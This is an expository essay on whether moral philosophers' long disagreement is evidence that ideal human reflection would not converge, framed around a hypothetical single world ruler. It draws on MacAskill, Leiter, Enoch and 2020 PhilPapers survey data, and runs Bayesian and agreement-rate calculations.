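# Moral Philosophers' Disagreement as Evidence about Whether Human Reflection Converges

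## Reflection, convergence and the question of a single ruler

Moral philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about how people ought to live and act, and they still disagree on the basic answers. One explanation is that the questions are hard and nobody has thought about them well enough yet. If so, people who thought for much longer, with better information and fewer mistakes, would come to share one view. A rival explanation is that careful thought leads people with different starting points to different conclusions, and that they would still disagree after more of it.

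Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal if power ever falls into very few hands. Suppose one person held lasting power over the whole world and reflected on ethics for as long as they liked before settling anything important. If anyone else in their place would have reached the same moral view, it hardly matters who the ruler is, provided the ruler does reflect and acts on the result. If not, everyone's future depends on the opinions one person started with, and perhaps on the order in which that person read certain books.

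*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, considers how likely humanity is to reach a "mostly-great" future, one that captures most of the value it could have had. They point out that if people reliably converged on the right moral view and cared about acting on it, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of ending well. The dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. A surprising number of those who commented on drafts believed this. In a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that they include people with quite anti-realist views, who roughly doubt that there are moral facts for a dictator to discover. He and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely.

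Their claim about the dictator assumes that humanity survives, that no early decision has already closed off the good outcomes, and that deliberate choices, rather than something like evolutionary competition, determine how things go. It also assumes that the dictator reflects, which actual rulers may not do.

Having a single ruler also removes the fallback of bargaining, in which Moorhouse and MacAskill put more of their hope. If only a minority holds the right view, it may still get most of what it wants by trading with people who want other things. For example, environmentalists could keep the Earth while those who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies. Under one ruler there is nobody to trade with, so the outcome depends entirely on where that person's reflection ends.

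### Reflection and its endpoint

*Reflection* means checking one's moral views for inconsistency, factual error and weak support, and revising them. A woman might oppose legal euthanasia because she expects doctors to start pressing frail patients into it. She reflects when she looks up what happened in countries that legalised it. She also reflects when she notices that her reasons for approving of switching off life support seem to cover euthanasia too, and tries to work out whether the two differ. Her *reflective endpoint* is the moral view she would hold once further reflection no longer changed her mind. Some people may have no endpoint, because they would go on revising forever or swing back and forth between two positions.

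Philosophers mostly reflect by adjusting their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a method that the American political philosopher John Rawls described in 1971 as *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, one starts from "considered" judgments, those a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. One then looks for principles that would account for them, and runs into conflicts. For example, the principle that one should always do whatever produces the most happiness looks attractive, but it seems to require a sheriff to frame an innocent man if that would prevent a deadly riot. One can amend the principle, or keep it and accept the framing, which philosophers call biting the bullet. In the "wide" version that Rawls endorsed, one considers every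 principle that might plausibly fit, with all the arguments for it, though he doubted that anyone could ever do so.

According to *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, "reflective equilibrium" also names the state that the method aims at and a theory of when beliefs are justified. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the best such state as one in which we have no inclination to revise anything further, which is close to a reflective endpoint.

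Reflective equilibrium does not screen starting judgments for their content, which is a problem for anyone hoping to trust a ruler who uses it. On the standard account, someone who confidently judges that random killing is morally required may start from that judgment. Defenders reply that judgments should be filtered during the process, when all the relevant theory can be considered. But someone whose initial commitment to such a judgment is unshakeable may still hold it in equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes. The method is also loosely defined. Beisbart, Betz and Brun complain in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that most descriptions of it have been fairly vague, and they propose a formal model with two components, an agent's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them.

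The ruler in the question has unlimited time, which no philosopher has. *Ideal reflection* means reflecting with full information and ample time, without reasoning errors or distorting pressures such as fear, flattery or the wish to fit in. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that people in such conditions would all reach one correct view. They find this idea implicit in much of the thinking about which values to give AI systems. They consider it optional, as Euclid's parallel postulate is in geometry, and doubtful, since some disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think. That evidence is indirect, because nobody has observed people reflecting under ideal conditions.

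Part of the reason to expect convergence comes from theorems about factual belief. *Change My View?* (2026), a paper on persuasion in online discussion, summarizes two of them, both about people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) showed that if two such people have non-dogmatic starting beliefs (roughly, neither rules out in advance what the other thinks possible) and see the same endless stream of evidence, their predictions will converge. Robert Aumann (1976) showed that if two such people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

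One theorem depends on the two people sharing evidence, and the other on their sharing starting probabilities. Moral disagreement may have no counterpart to either. Two people can agree on every fact about the sheriff and the riot and still disagree about whether he should frame the man, and it is hard to say what further observation would settle it. Some moral disputes, though, are really about facts. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may disagree only about what would happen once it was legal, and in such cases the theorems give some reason to hope they will come to agree.

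### What "convergence" can mean

Moorhouse and MacAskill look for a demanding kind of convergence, which they call WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational). Convergence is *widespread* when most people, or most of those with power, hold the same view. It is also *reflective convergence* if they reached that view by reflecting from different starting points. Convergence is *accurate* when the shared view is correct, if there is a correct one. It is *motivational* when people are also motivated to act on the view.

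Convergence can be widespread without being accurate or motivational. Imagine that after centuries of thought everyone agrees that the well-off must give most of their income to strangers in need, and that the suffering of animals counts for nothing. If animal suffering does in fact count, this convergence is not accurate. If the well-off also go on spending as before, fully convinced that they shouldn't, it is not motivational either.

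People can also come to agree without reflection. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the episode to illustrate how pressure to conform outwardly can eventually change what people believe. A world under one ruler might come to share the ruler's view in the same way, and that agreement would not be evidence that the view was right.

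A ruler who loves wildlife and believes that protecting it is best might go on protecting it even after learning that something else was better. Another ruler might want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and would change course on learning the same thing. Philosophers say that the wildlife lover wants the good *de re* and the other ruler wants it *de dicto*. Moorhouse and MacAskill mean the *de dicto* kind of motivation, which makes sense because further reflection would not change what the wildlife lover does. A ruler need not start with the *de dicto* motive. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, they allow that, on strong forms of moral realism, reflection itself might produce it.

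Even the same person might reach different views by reflecting in different ways. A ruler could start from the same opinions twice, and reflect once by reading Kant and once by spending a year working in a hospice. If the two routes ended in different views, the ruler would have no single reflective endpoint for anyone to trust or distrust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls acknowledged that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that the course of reflection may affect the principles a person settles on. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, raises a similar problem for the theory that what you ought to do depends on what an idealised version of you would want. He argues that idealising a person yields too many ideal selves to give a determinate answer, and he looks for a way to choose among their recommendations.

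If reflection led to one view from every starting point and by every route, each person's endpoint would be stable. But people could also have stable endpoints that all differ from one another. So evidence that individuals are unstable counts against reflective convergence, while evidence that they are stable does little to support it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking to show how it might drive views apart. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has reflected so little that it has only walked the ten metres, so present agreement is weak evidence that views would still agree after much more reflection. The footnotes to *Convergence and Compromise* include a mathematical version, in which each person's view wanders at random over a plane (independent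 Brownian motions from a common origin). A view's expected distance from the origin grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between two views is √2 times as large. A hundred times more reflection therefore leaves people ten times further apart on average. The same mathematics applies if the two walkers are one ruler reflecting on two occasions.

However, the model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards any particular place, which is more or less the point at issue. If better arguments pulled everyone towards one spot, the distance between walkers would stop growing, and with a strong enough pull they would finish close together.

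### The views in dispute

*Normative ethics* is the study of what makes acts right or outcomes good. Most of its theories belong to one of three families, and one case can introduce all three. Suppose a man with a knife asks where your friend is hiding, and you know. Should you lie?

*Consequentialism* puts outcomes first. The lie saves a life and does almost no harm, so you should tell it. *Deontology* puts duties and constraints first, and deontologists disagree about the case. Immanuel Kant, who discussed a similar example in 1797, held that the lie would still be wrong. Others say that the duty to protect your friend matters more, or that a would-be murderer has no right to the truth. *Virtue ethics* puts good character first, so it focuses on what an honest, brave and kind person would do. Such a person would probably lie, and might regret having to.

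Nearly everyone except strict Kantians would lie to the murderer, but the families of moral theory disagree about whether a sheriff should frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. The reasoning that led the consequentialist to lie now favours framing him, while a deontologist who was willing to lie to the murderer will refuse.

This pattern of agreement in familiar cases and conflict in unfamiliar ones is a problem for a ruler with unusual powers. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar pattern in theories of well-being. Health is good for people whether well-being consists in pleasure or in getting what one wants, so both theories favour hospitals. But someone able to design lives would have to choose between the theories, because a life designed for maximal pleasure might contain hardly any wants. Even two people who agreed that well-being consists in pleasure would face *free parameters*,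 choices within a moral view that argument and evidence leave open, such as which of the countless possible pleasures is best.

*Metaethics* is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. *Moral realists* believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and *anti-realists* deny this. Either view is compatible with convergence or with lasting disagreement. There could be moral facts that people never find, or find and ignore. People could also converge without any such facts because they share a psychology, and presumably the anti-realists who surprised MacAskill have something like this in mind.

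Metaethics does change what it means for the ruler's endpoint to be accurate. For a realist, the endpoint is accurate if it matches the moral facts. An anti-realist can at most ask whether it matches what someone else would endorse, perhaps after reflection of their own. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect WAM-convergence to fail on either view, for different reasons. They suggest that readers who think realism is a confused idea can instead ask whether only humans would converge with one another, or whether aliens and AIs would converge with them too.

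### Philosophers as a test group

No one can run the experiment with the ruler. The closest substitute is to study people who have already reflected a great deal, and moral philosophers are the natural choice. Reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in their field, so they already do roughly what the ruler would do. They know the standard arguments and objections, and they publish their views where colleagues will criticize them. The general public is a worse test because many people may have no general moral principles, or have ones that conflict, and the public's opinions do not line up with the theoretical divides among philosophers, such as the one between Kantians and utilitarians.

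A simple measure of convergence in such a group is its *agreement rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen respondents who each picked a single listed answer picked the same one. A profession split evenly among three theories has an agreement rate of one in three. If nine in ten members held the same theory, the rate would be just over four in five.

One obvious doubt about this test is that philosophers are an unusual sample. They chose the profession and were selected by it, and it rewards people for defending new positions, which could make disagreement look deeper than it is. Their shared training could instead hide differences that would appear among people from more varied backgrounds. The theories they already hold may also strongly influence their judgments about cases. For this reason, some writers covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry would rather test principles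 against the public's judgments.

The other doubt is that philosophers' reflection is far from ideal. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that professional philosophers were prone to *order effects*, changes in a judgment caused only by the order in which cases are presented. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced these effects. An ideal reasoner would not make such errors, so better reflection might remove some of the disagreement among philosophers.

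## The argument from philosophers' disagreement to non-convergence

Even if philosophers are an imperfect sample, their record looks bad for anyone who hopes that reflection leads everyone to one view. The argument against convergence goes like this:

1. Moral philosophers disagree deeply about ethics, and have done so for a long time.
2. They have reflected on ethics more than other people, and more carefully.
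3. The best explanation of their disagreement is not some error that more reflection would remove.
4. So further reflection would probably not bring human beings to one view.

Surveys and the history of ethics provide evidence about premise 1, and experiments on philosophers' judgment provide evidence about premise 2. Premise 3 is harder to test because it is about why philosophers disagree, which nobody can observe directly, so one has to ask which explanation fits best. Suppose ten careful land surveyors measure the same field and report very different areas. Most of them may have made mistakes, or the field may have no definite edge. If they check one another's work for years and their figures get no closer, the lack of a definite edge starts to look like the better explanation.

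The conclusion includes the word "probably" because the argument extrapolates from philosophers to everyone, and from the reflection people have done so far to far more of it. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect convergence. For example, people who talked to each other for ten thousand years might become alike without anyone correcting an error.

### Mackie, Loeb and Leiter

The argument grew out of an older one against moral realism. John Mackie gave the best-known modern version, which he called the argument from relativity, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He argued from the variation in moral codes between societies and periods, and between groups within one society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he thought this variation was easier to explain if the codes reflect ways of life than if they are perceptions,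 most of them badly distorted, of objective values. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He attributed disagreement among scientists, by contrast, to speculation based on too little evidence.

One can learn little about reflection from Mackie's evidence, because most people absorb their society's moral code without examining it much. Some of the variation between codes may also come from different beliefs about facts, such as what happens after death.

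Don Loeb dealt more directly with philosophers' disagreement in "Moral Realism and the Argument from Disagreement" (1998). He thought it very unlikely that disagreement about non-moral facts explains why the long debate between Kantians and utilitarians (consequentialists who want to maximise total well-being) continues. The two sides can agree about which action is right and still disagree about what makes it right.

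In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement in Nietzsche* (2014), Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher at the University of Chicago, points to the failure of moral philosophers, over two thousand years, to reach a rational consensus on any basic proposition. He sets aside the customs of distant societies and ordinary disagreements over particular cases.

In a working-paper version of the chapter, Leiter (2009) uses a series of questions to illustrate that the disagreement exists at several levels. Is an action right because of the reasons behind it or because of its consequences? If consequences are what matter, should people aim at well-being or at human excellence? If well-being, does it consist in getting what one wants, in getting what one would want under ideal conditions, or in something that has nothing to do with wants? Philosophers defend each of these answers, and others reject the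 opening question because they think ethics is about character. In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), a short version for the National Humanities Center, Leiter calls these disagreements "amazingly intractable" and says that lifelong Kantians never convert to utilitarianism, or vice versa. He gives no figures for this claim, but surveys could check it.

Leiter takes his explanation from Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German philosopher. Nietzsche thought that moral philosophers start from a hunch or a wish and look for reasons afterwards, while pretending that cold logic led them to their view. He credited the Sophists of ancient Greece with noticing that one can construct a plausible case for any morality. Leiter adds that every moral argument needs premises, and people differ in their psychological needs, so whatever the premises are, somebody will find them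 acceptable. This produces many theories that look well supported to those who hold them, with no moral facts behind any of them.

In his replies to commentators for the National Humanities Center (2010), Leiter reports that Clark and Dudrick deny that Nietzsche argued this way and think he rejected the philosophers' arguments because the arguments fail. But the inference could be good even if Nietzsche never made it.

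For premise 3, Leiter needs a reason to think that the philosophers' disagreement doesn't come from error. He argues that the usual sources of error don't seem to apply. Moral philosophers devote their lives to careful reasoning, and many in the past were rich or indifferent to money, so they had little material reason to prefer one theory to another. He gives the example of Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard law professors who argued in 2002 that policymakers should ignore fairness because fair policies sometimes leave everybody worse off. They are neither stupid nor ignorant, and Leiter can't find a mistake in their reasoning that a Kantian could point out without assuming that the Kantian is right.

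Nietzsche himself is an even harder case. He seems to have been willing to sacrifice the well-being of most people so that a few like Goethe and Beethoven could flourish. If a culture of equality did prevent such people from developing, it is difficult to say what fact or rule of logic he overlooked.

Leiter admits that philosophers might share a cognitive defect that nobody has spotted, but he thinks realists have to say what the defect is before anyone should take the possibility seriously. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it is a bad one for estimating what would happen after far more reflection. Nobody in 1700 could say why doctors kept failing to cure infections, and that was no reason to think they would always fail.

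Nietzsche's diagnosis also leaves some room for convergence. Someone who reflected for centuries would presumably learn which of their convictions began as wishes, and might then give up some of those convictions. Whether they would agree with others who had done the same depends on how much their remaining needs differed, and Leiter's argument from history can't settle that.

### What disagreement could threaten

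David Enoch, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, defends a strong form of realism, which holds that there are objective moral truths that do not reduce to facts about nature. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), he examines ten versions of the argument from disagreement and concludes that disagreement by itself has almost no weight against realism.

He thinks some versions are confused. Ancient Greeks accepted slavery and people today condemn it, but the Greeks could have been mistaken, so it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether slavery is wrong. Other versions raise serious problems, but disagreement plays only a small part in them. For example, it is hard to explain how people could come to know objective moral truths, but it would be just as hard if everyone agreed about them.

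Enoch gives more credit to the version that infers anti-realism as the best explanation of moral disagreement. He thinks realists can reply that moral questions are complicated, that people reason badly, and above all that people's interests distort their beliefs. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, self-interest can explain why nearly everybody rejects their view, since accepting it would mean either giving up most of one's belongings or admitting to being a terrible person. It would be much stranger if people's moral views ran against their interests, for example if the slave-owning American South had condemned slavery and the North had approved of it.

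This explanation works better for the public than for philosophers. Self-interest could make some philosophers resist utilitarianism, which tends to require large sacrifices from the well-off. It is less clear why self-interest would lead one professor to Kant and another on the same salary to Aristotle. Professional pride may be a better explanation, since someone who has defended Kant in print for thirty years has a lot to lose by changing sides. A ruler with no colleagues to impress would not face that pressure, but would face others.

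Enoch also considers disputes in which neither side seems to have made a mistake. Suppose Joan and John, both careful and sober, do the same long calculation and get different results. At least one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can yet say where. Enoch argues that someone who is already a realist may likewise take a moral disagreement itself as evidence that one side has made a mistake.

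That defence may protect realism, but it offers little comfort to people living under the ruler. Joan and John can usually find the mistake by checking each other's working, whereas Kantians and utilitarians have checked each other's arguments for more than two centuries without agreeing on who is wrong. If a moral error can survive that sort of checking, a ruler might keep it through any amount of reflection.

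If ideal reflection is defined as removing all errors, including moral ones, then realism implies that everyone who reflected ideally would agree on whatever the moral facts settle. But the definition alone would guarantee that agreement, and we would already need to know the right moral answers to tell whether a particular ruler had reflected ideally.

### Truth, knowledge and convergence

People who argue from disagreement often run together three different conclusions:

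- There are no moral truths.
- There may be moral truths, but nobody knows them, or at least nobody knows the disputed ones.
- People would not come to share one moral view, however much they reflected.

Mackie and Leiter both argue that there are no moral truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie's explanation of moral codes doesn't show this by itself, because ways of life could shape people's moral opinions whether or not there were moral facts. Inferring the absence of moral truths from disagreement requires a further assumption linking truth to agreement. One such assumption, proposed by David Wiggins in 1987, is that if something is true, people will converge on it in favourable circumstances.

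Sarah McGrath (2008) argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. She applies this to contested issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. But her argument is about what people know now. Even if philosophers don't know today whether eating meat is wrong, philosophers in five hundred years might all agree about it and know the answer.

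The conclusion about convergence is enough to decide whether it matters who the ruler is. If people who reflected as long as they liked would end up with different views, the choice of ruler matters whether or not any of those views is true.

Enoch, a realist, accepts something close to non-convergence. He grants that careful use of reflective equilibrium might remove some moral disagreement, but he finds it highly implausible that it would remove all of it. He thinks this does not damage realism, because people can fail to see the truth for many reasons, including stupidity, closed-mindedness and strange beliefs about what counts as evidence. Although a real ruler might have any of these defects, ideal reflection should remove most of them, so Enoch has not conceded that ideal reflectors would disagree.

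Realists who accept Wiggins's principle can't be so relaxed, because they have to expect convergence in favourable circumstances, at least about whatever is true. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame doctoral dissertation, is partly about "convergentist" realists, who grant that one kind of disagreement would be a problem for realism but deny that the documented disagreements are of that kind.

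According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists who want moral facts to be knowable can claim only that people in good conditions are able to know some moral truths, such as that pain is bad, and stay agnostic about whether anyone can discover the most general and theoretical ones. This position may suit realists, but it is less reassuring for the subjects of a ruler able to design lives, because the ruler would have to rely on views about those general and theoretical truths.

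### Does the argument undermine itself?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about free will and what knowledge is, as well as about ethics. They also disagree about whether the argument from disagreement is any good. If intractable disagreement shows that there are no facts about a subject, there would seem to be no facts about free will either. Russ Shafer-Landau finds this absurd, since people either act freely or they don't. There would also be no fact about whether disagreement supports anti-realism, so the argument would undermine itself. Enoch thinks this makes it very hard to construct a version that works.

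Leiter answers the two complaints separately. He is willing to give up on truth in much of philosophy, but he wants to examine each dispute on its merits, since some are easy to explain in other ways. He adds that Nietzsche would not have minded, because he believed philosophers build their theories of reality and knowledge to serve their moral aims.

Leiter replies that the dispute over the argument itself is too recent to count as intractable. Even if it did persist, the best explanation might be that moral philosophers are defending their livelihoods, since their careers depend on ethics being a serious subject and the argument implies that it isn't.

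This reply is in tension with Leiter's case for premise 3, where he played down the influence of livelihood on moral philosophers. If professional stakes can keep them from accepting a good argument about their subject, perhaps such stakes can also keep a Kantian from accepting a good argument for utilitarianism. Leiter could answer that Kantians and utilitarians share an interest in the survival of moral philosophy, so this interest can't explain their disagreement. That seems right, but each also has a reputation tied to one theory, and it is hard to see why concern for that reputation wouldn't sway them if the shared interest sways them so strongly.

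Pölzler argues in *Moral Disagreement, Anti-Realism, and the Worry about Overgeneralization* that the objections that arguments from moral disagreement prove too much and defeat themselves are both rather weak.

The charge of self-defeat is much weaker still against the argument for non-convergence. The conclusion is a prediction about what people would come to believe, and a prediction can be true even if people never agree about it. If philosophers were still arguing about moral convergence in a thousand years, this additional long-running dispute would be no reason to think the prediction was false. Disagreement over the argument should still make people less sure of it. Someone who is 90% confident in non-convergence and knows that equally careful philosophers reject the reasoning should probably be less confident.

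### How far disagreement should change one's mind

The conclusion is about what would probably happen, so it helps to state the argument in terms of probability. Enoch allows that one could restate the inference to the best explanation this way. In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it would be if views would eventually converge, compared with how likely it would be if they would not.

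Suppose someone starts out thinking that convergence and non-convergence are equally likely. They then consider the fact that moral philosophers, after some two thousand years, disagree about as much as they do. If views would never converge, disagreement like this is close to certain. Call the probability 0.95, which leaves a little room for fashion or social pressure to have produced agreement anyway. If views would eventually converge, the process might still have a long way to go, so disagreement like this would also be fairly likely. Say 0.7. The new probability of convergence is then

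(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

So confidence in convergence falls from 50% to 42%. That is a small change for two thousand years of argument.

Now suppose that a subject on which people will eventually converge should already have produced agreement, so that disagreement like ours would have a probability of only 0.2. The same calculation then puts the probability of convergence at 0.1 / 0.575, or about 17%. These numbers are illustrations, but the two calculations differ only in how likely such a subject would be to still show this much disagreement after so long. People who draw different lessons from the philosophers' disagreement may therefore be disagreeing about how quickly convergence would happen.

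The two guesses imply different speeds of convergence if we assume that a convergent subject has the same chance of settling in every century. A 0.7 chance of still being unsettled after two thousand years gives a half-life of about 3,900 years, meaning that the subject has an even chance of settling within that time. A 0.2 chance gives a half-life of about 860 years. Leiter's comparison of ethics with the sciences, where researchers from different cultures agree on at least some central propositions, suggests the faster rate.

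The result also depends on the date from which we start counting. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. If only the last two hundred years count, a subject with a half-life of 860 years would have a 0.85 probability of still being unsettled, and confidence in convergence would fall only to 47%.

Leiter puts a lot of weight on how long the disagreement has lasted, and on the Bayesian picture he has a point. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane had suggested that the mere possibility of disagreement between philosophers who had made no cognitive error would be just as worrying as actual disagreement. Leiter (2009) replied on his blog that persistence and intractability help to show why people disagree. A decade of disagreement would be weak evidence of non-convergence, because philosophers could have disagreed for that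 long on almost any subject, whether or not they were going to converge. Two thousand years of disagreement are stronger evidence, if philosophers were seriously working on the subject for most of that time.

Starting points also matter because, as Enoch stresses, people judge competing explanations against what they already believe. Someone who begins 90% confident in convergence, perhaps because they think that moral truths exist and that reason can find them, drops to 87% on the slow assumption and to 65% on the fast one. Someone who begins at 10% drops to 8% or 2%. The first person would still expect convergence after granting everything in Leiter's history, and only another kind of evidence, such as signs that the disagreement is widening, could change their mind.

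## What surveys show about philosophers' moral views

The argument against convergence starts from the claim that moral philosophers disagree deeply about ethics. Leiter supports this claim with historical examples, but surveys of living philosophers can measure the disagreement. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of their 2020 PhilPapers Survey, conducted through an online index of philosophical writing. It had 100 multiple-choice questions, about 30 of them on value theory, which includes ethics, politics and aesthetics. Everyone who completed the survey was given the 40 main questions and at least ten of the other 60, and about half went through all 100.

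### Who took part

Bourget and Chalmers tried to survey every permanent or tenure-track philosopher in departments with at least four members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, along with philosophers in other countries who had published in English. They emailed these 7,685 people up to three times in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Of these, 1,004 worked in the United States. The analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities, was chosen by 1,430 respondents, and 113 chose the continental tradition, which grew out of German and French philosophy.

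A low response rate is a problem if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Bourget and Chalmers could check for some differences because they had basic information about nearly everyone they invited. Among respondents, specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of what exists and the study of knowledge) were overrepresented by about half, and women were underrepresented by about a quarter. When they reweighted the answers to correct for gender and specialism, few results moved by more than three percentage points. Support for moral realism fell by about two points, and support for virtue ethics rose by about two. They think other biases are likely, but they know too little about the people who didn't reply to measure them.

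### Counting answers

On most questions, respondents could accept or lean towards one of the listed answers. They could also endorse several, write in another view, or say that the question was too unclear or had no correct answer. Because many endorsed several, there are two ways to count support for an answer. The *inclusive* share includes everyone who endorsed it, while the *exclusive* share includes only those who endorsed no other answer. A philosopher who accepts both deontology and virtue ethics is counted in the inclusive share of each but in the exclusive share of neither.

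The choice of count makes a large difference in normative ethics. On the inclusive count, 37.0% of respondents favoured virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism. On the exclusive count, the figures were 25.0%, 19.7% and 21.4%, so consequentialism ranked ahead of deontology. Nearly four in ten of the philosophers who endorsed deontology also endorsed another theory.

The agreement rate uses the exclusive shares, since it covers only respondents who picked a single listed answer. If a fraction *p* of them picked some answer, the chance that both members of a random pair picked it is *p* × *p*, so one squares the fraction for each answer and adds up the results. For normative ethics, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* page gives exclusive shares of 25.04%, 21.42% and 19.70%, which add up to 66.16%. Dividing each share by that total leaves out the "other" answers and gives fractions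 of 0.378, 0.324 and 0.298. The agreement rate is then

0.378² + 0.324² + 0.298² ≈ 0.34.

Philosophers who chose one theory agree with each other hardly more often than the 33% expected if they had picked among the three at random.

The lowest possible rate depends on how many answers were on the list. It is 50% with two answers, 33% with three and 20% with five. So an agreement rate of 50% means some real agreement on a three-way question, but on a two-way question it is as low as the rate can go. One way to compare them is to ask how far a rate has risen from its floor towards 100%:

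(agreement rate − floor) / (1 − floor).

This is zero when the camps are equal and 100% when everyone agrees. For normative ethics it is about 1%.

### The figures on ethics

The question on moral principles was whether morality rests on general principles (*generalism*) or whether what matters varies too much from case to case for any principle to capture it (*particularism*). On well-being, *hedonists* think that pleasure is what is good for people, and *desire theorists* think that getting what they want is. *Objective list theorists* think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

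A more detailed question, headed "Morality", divided metaethical views into five. *Non-naturalists* think there are moral facts in addition to facts about nature, while *naturalist realists* think moral facts are facts about nature. *Constructivists* think moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned in a suitable way. *Expressivists* think moral claims express attitudes, much as cheering does. *Error theorists*, such as Mackie, think moral claims are attempts to state moral facts, but that there are no such facts.

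Two other questions were about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the trolley problem, one can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, one can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path.

The table gives inclusive shares in percent, with exclusive shares in brackets. The last column is the distance from the floor to full agreement, calculated as above.

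| Question | Shares | Agreement rate | Floor | Above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 37.0 (25.0), deontology 32.1 (19.7), consequentialism 30.6 (21.4) | 34% | 33% | 1% |
| Metaethics | moral realism 62.1 (61.6), anti-realism 26.1 (25.8) | 58% | 50% | 17% |
| Morality | naturalist realism 31.6 (28.1), non-naturalism 26.6 (24.2), constructivism 20.8 (17.7), expressivism 10.6 (8.2), error theory 5.3 (3.9) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
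| Well-being | objective list 53.2 (49.9), desire satisfaction 18.6 (15.1), hedonism 12.7 (10.1) | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Moral principles | generalism 54.6 (53.0), particularism 33.7 (32.0) | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| Eating animals | meat and animal products permissible 48.0 (47.1), only animal products 26.5 (23.9), neither 18.4 (16.5) | 40% | 33% | 10% |
| Environmental ethics | non-anthropocentric 50.7 (48.8), anthropocentric 42.2 (40.4) | 50% | 50% | 1% |
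| Footbridge | don't push 56.0 (55.8), push 22.0 (21.6) | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Human genetic engineering | permissible 64.2 (64.2), impermissible 19.5 (19.5) | 64% | 50% | 29% |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75.1 (75.0), permissible 17.7 (17.7) | 69% | 50% | 38% |
| Trolley problem | switch 63.4 (62.5), don't switch 13.3 (12.6) | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Abortion in the first trimester | permissible 81.7 (81.4), impermissible 13.1 (12.8) | 76% | 50% | 53% |

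Moral realism has a clear majority, but realists are divided. The agreement rate is 58% on the two-way question and falls to 26% on the five-way question, where realists had to choose between two accounts of what moral facts are. Philosophers who chose the same label may also disagree about theories for which the survey had no finer question. Two consequentialists count as agreeing even if one wants to maximise pleasure and the other wants to satisfy people's desires, and two objective list theorists count as agreeing even if their lists have nothing in common. The 50% agreement rate for well-being therefore probably overstates agreement about what to give people.

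The survey could in principle have missed a consensus because some philosophers didn't reply. If two-thirds of all the philosophers invited favoured virtue ethics and the rest divided equally between the other two theories, the agreement rate would be 50%. But only 38% of the respondents who picked a single theory picked virtue ethics, so about 75% of non-respondents would have to favour it. There is no obvious reason why philosophers who didn't reply to three emails would favour virtue ethics so much more often than those who did.

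The "other" answers are a more serious difficulty, because the agreement rate leaves out a third of those who answered the normative ethics question. About 15% of respondents combined theories, and another 18% gave some other answer. Bourget and Chalmers point out that the combined answers alone understate the popularity of mixed views, because 31 people in the second group wrote in pluralism, the view that several basic moral considerations matter and none reduces to the rest.

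Even if every philosopher became a pluralist like these and agreed that each camp has part of the truth, they could still disagree about a lot. They could agree that outcomes, duties and character all matter but disagree about how much each one matters, and such weights are a good example of a free parameter. One pluralist might think that the duty not to kill outweighs saving two lives but not five, and another that it outweighs saving a thousand. They would give the same answer on normative ethics and opposite answers about the footbridge.

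Counting each respondent in the "other" group as disagreeing with everyone else gives the lowest rate of agreement the data allow. On that count, two random respondents agree only 15% of the time on the normative ethics question, but they still agree 68% of the time on abortion and 59% on capital punishment.

### Divided about theory, united about practice?

The figures for abortion and capital punishment suggest that philosophers might mostly agree about which acts are right even when they disagree about why. That would matter because people who live under a ruler care more about what the ruler does than about the theory behind it.

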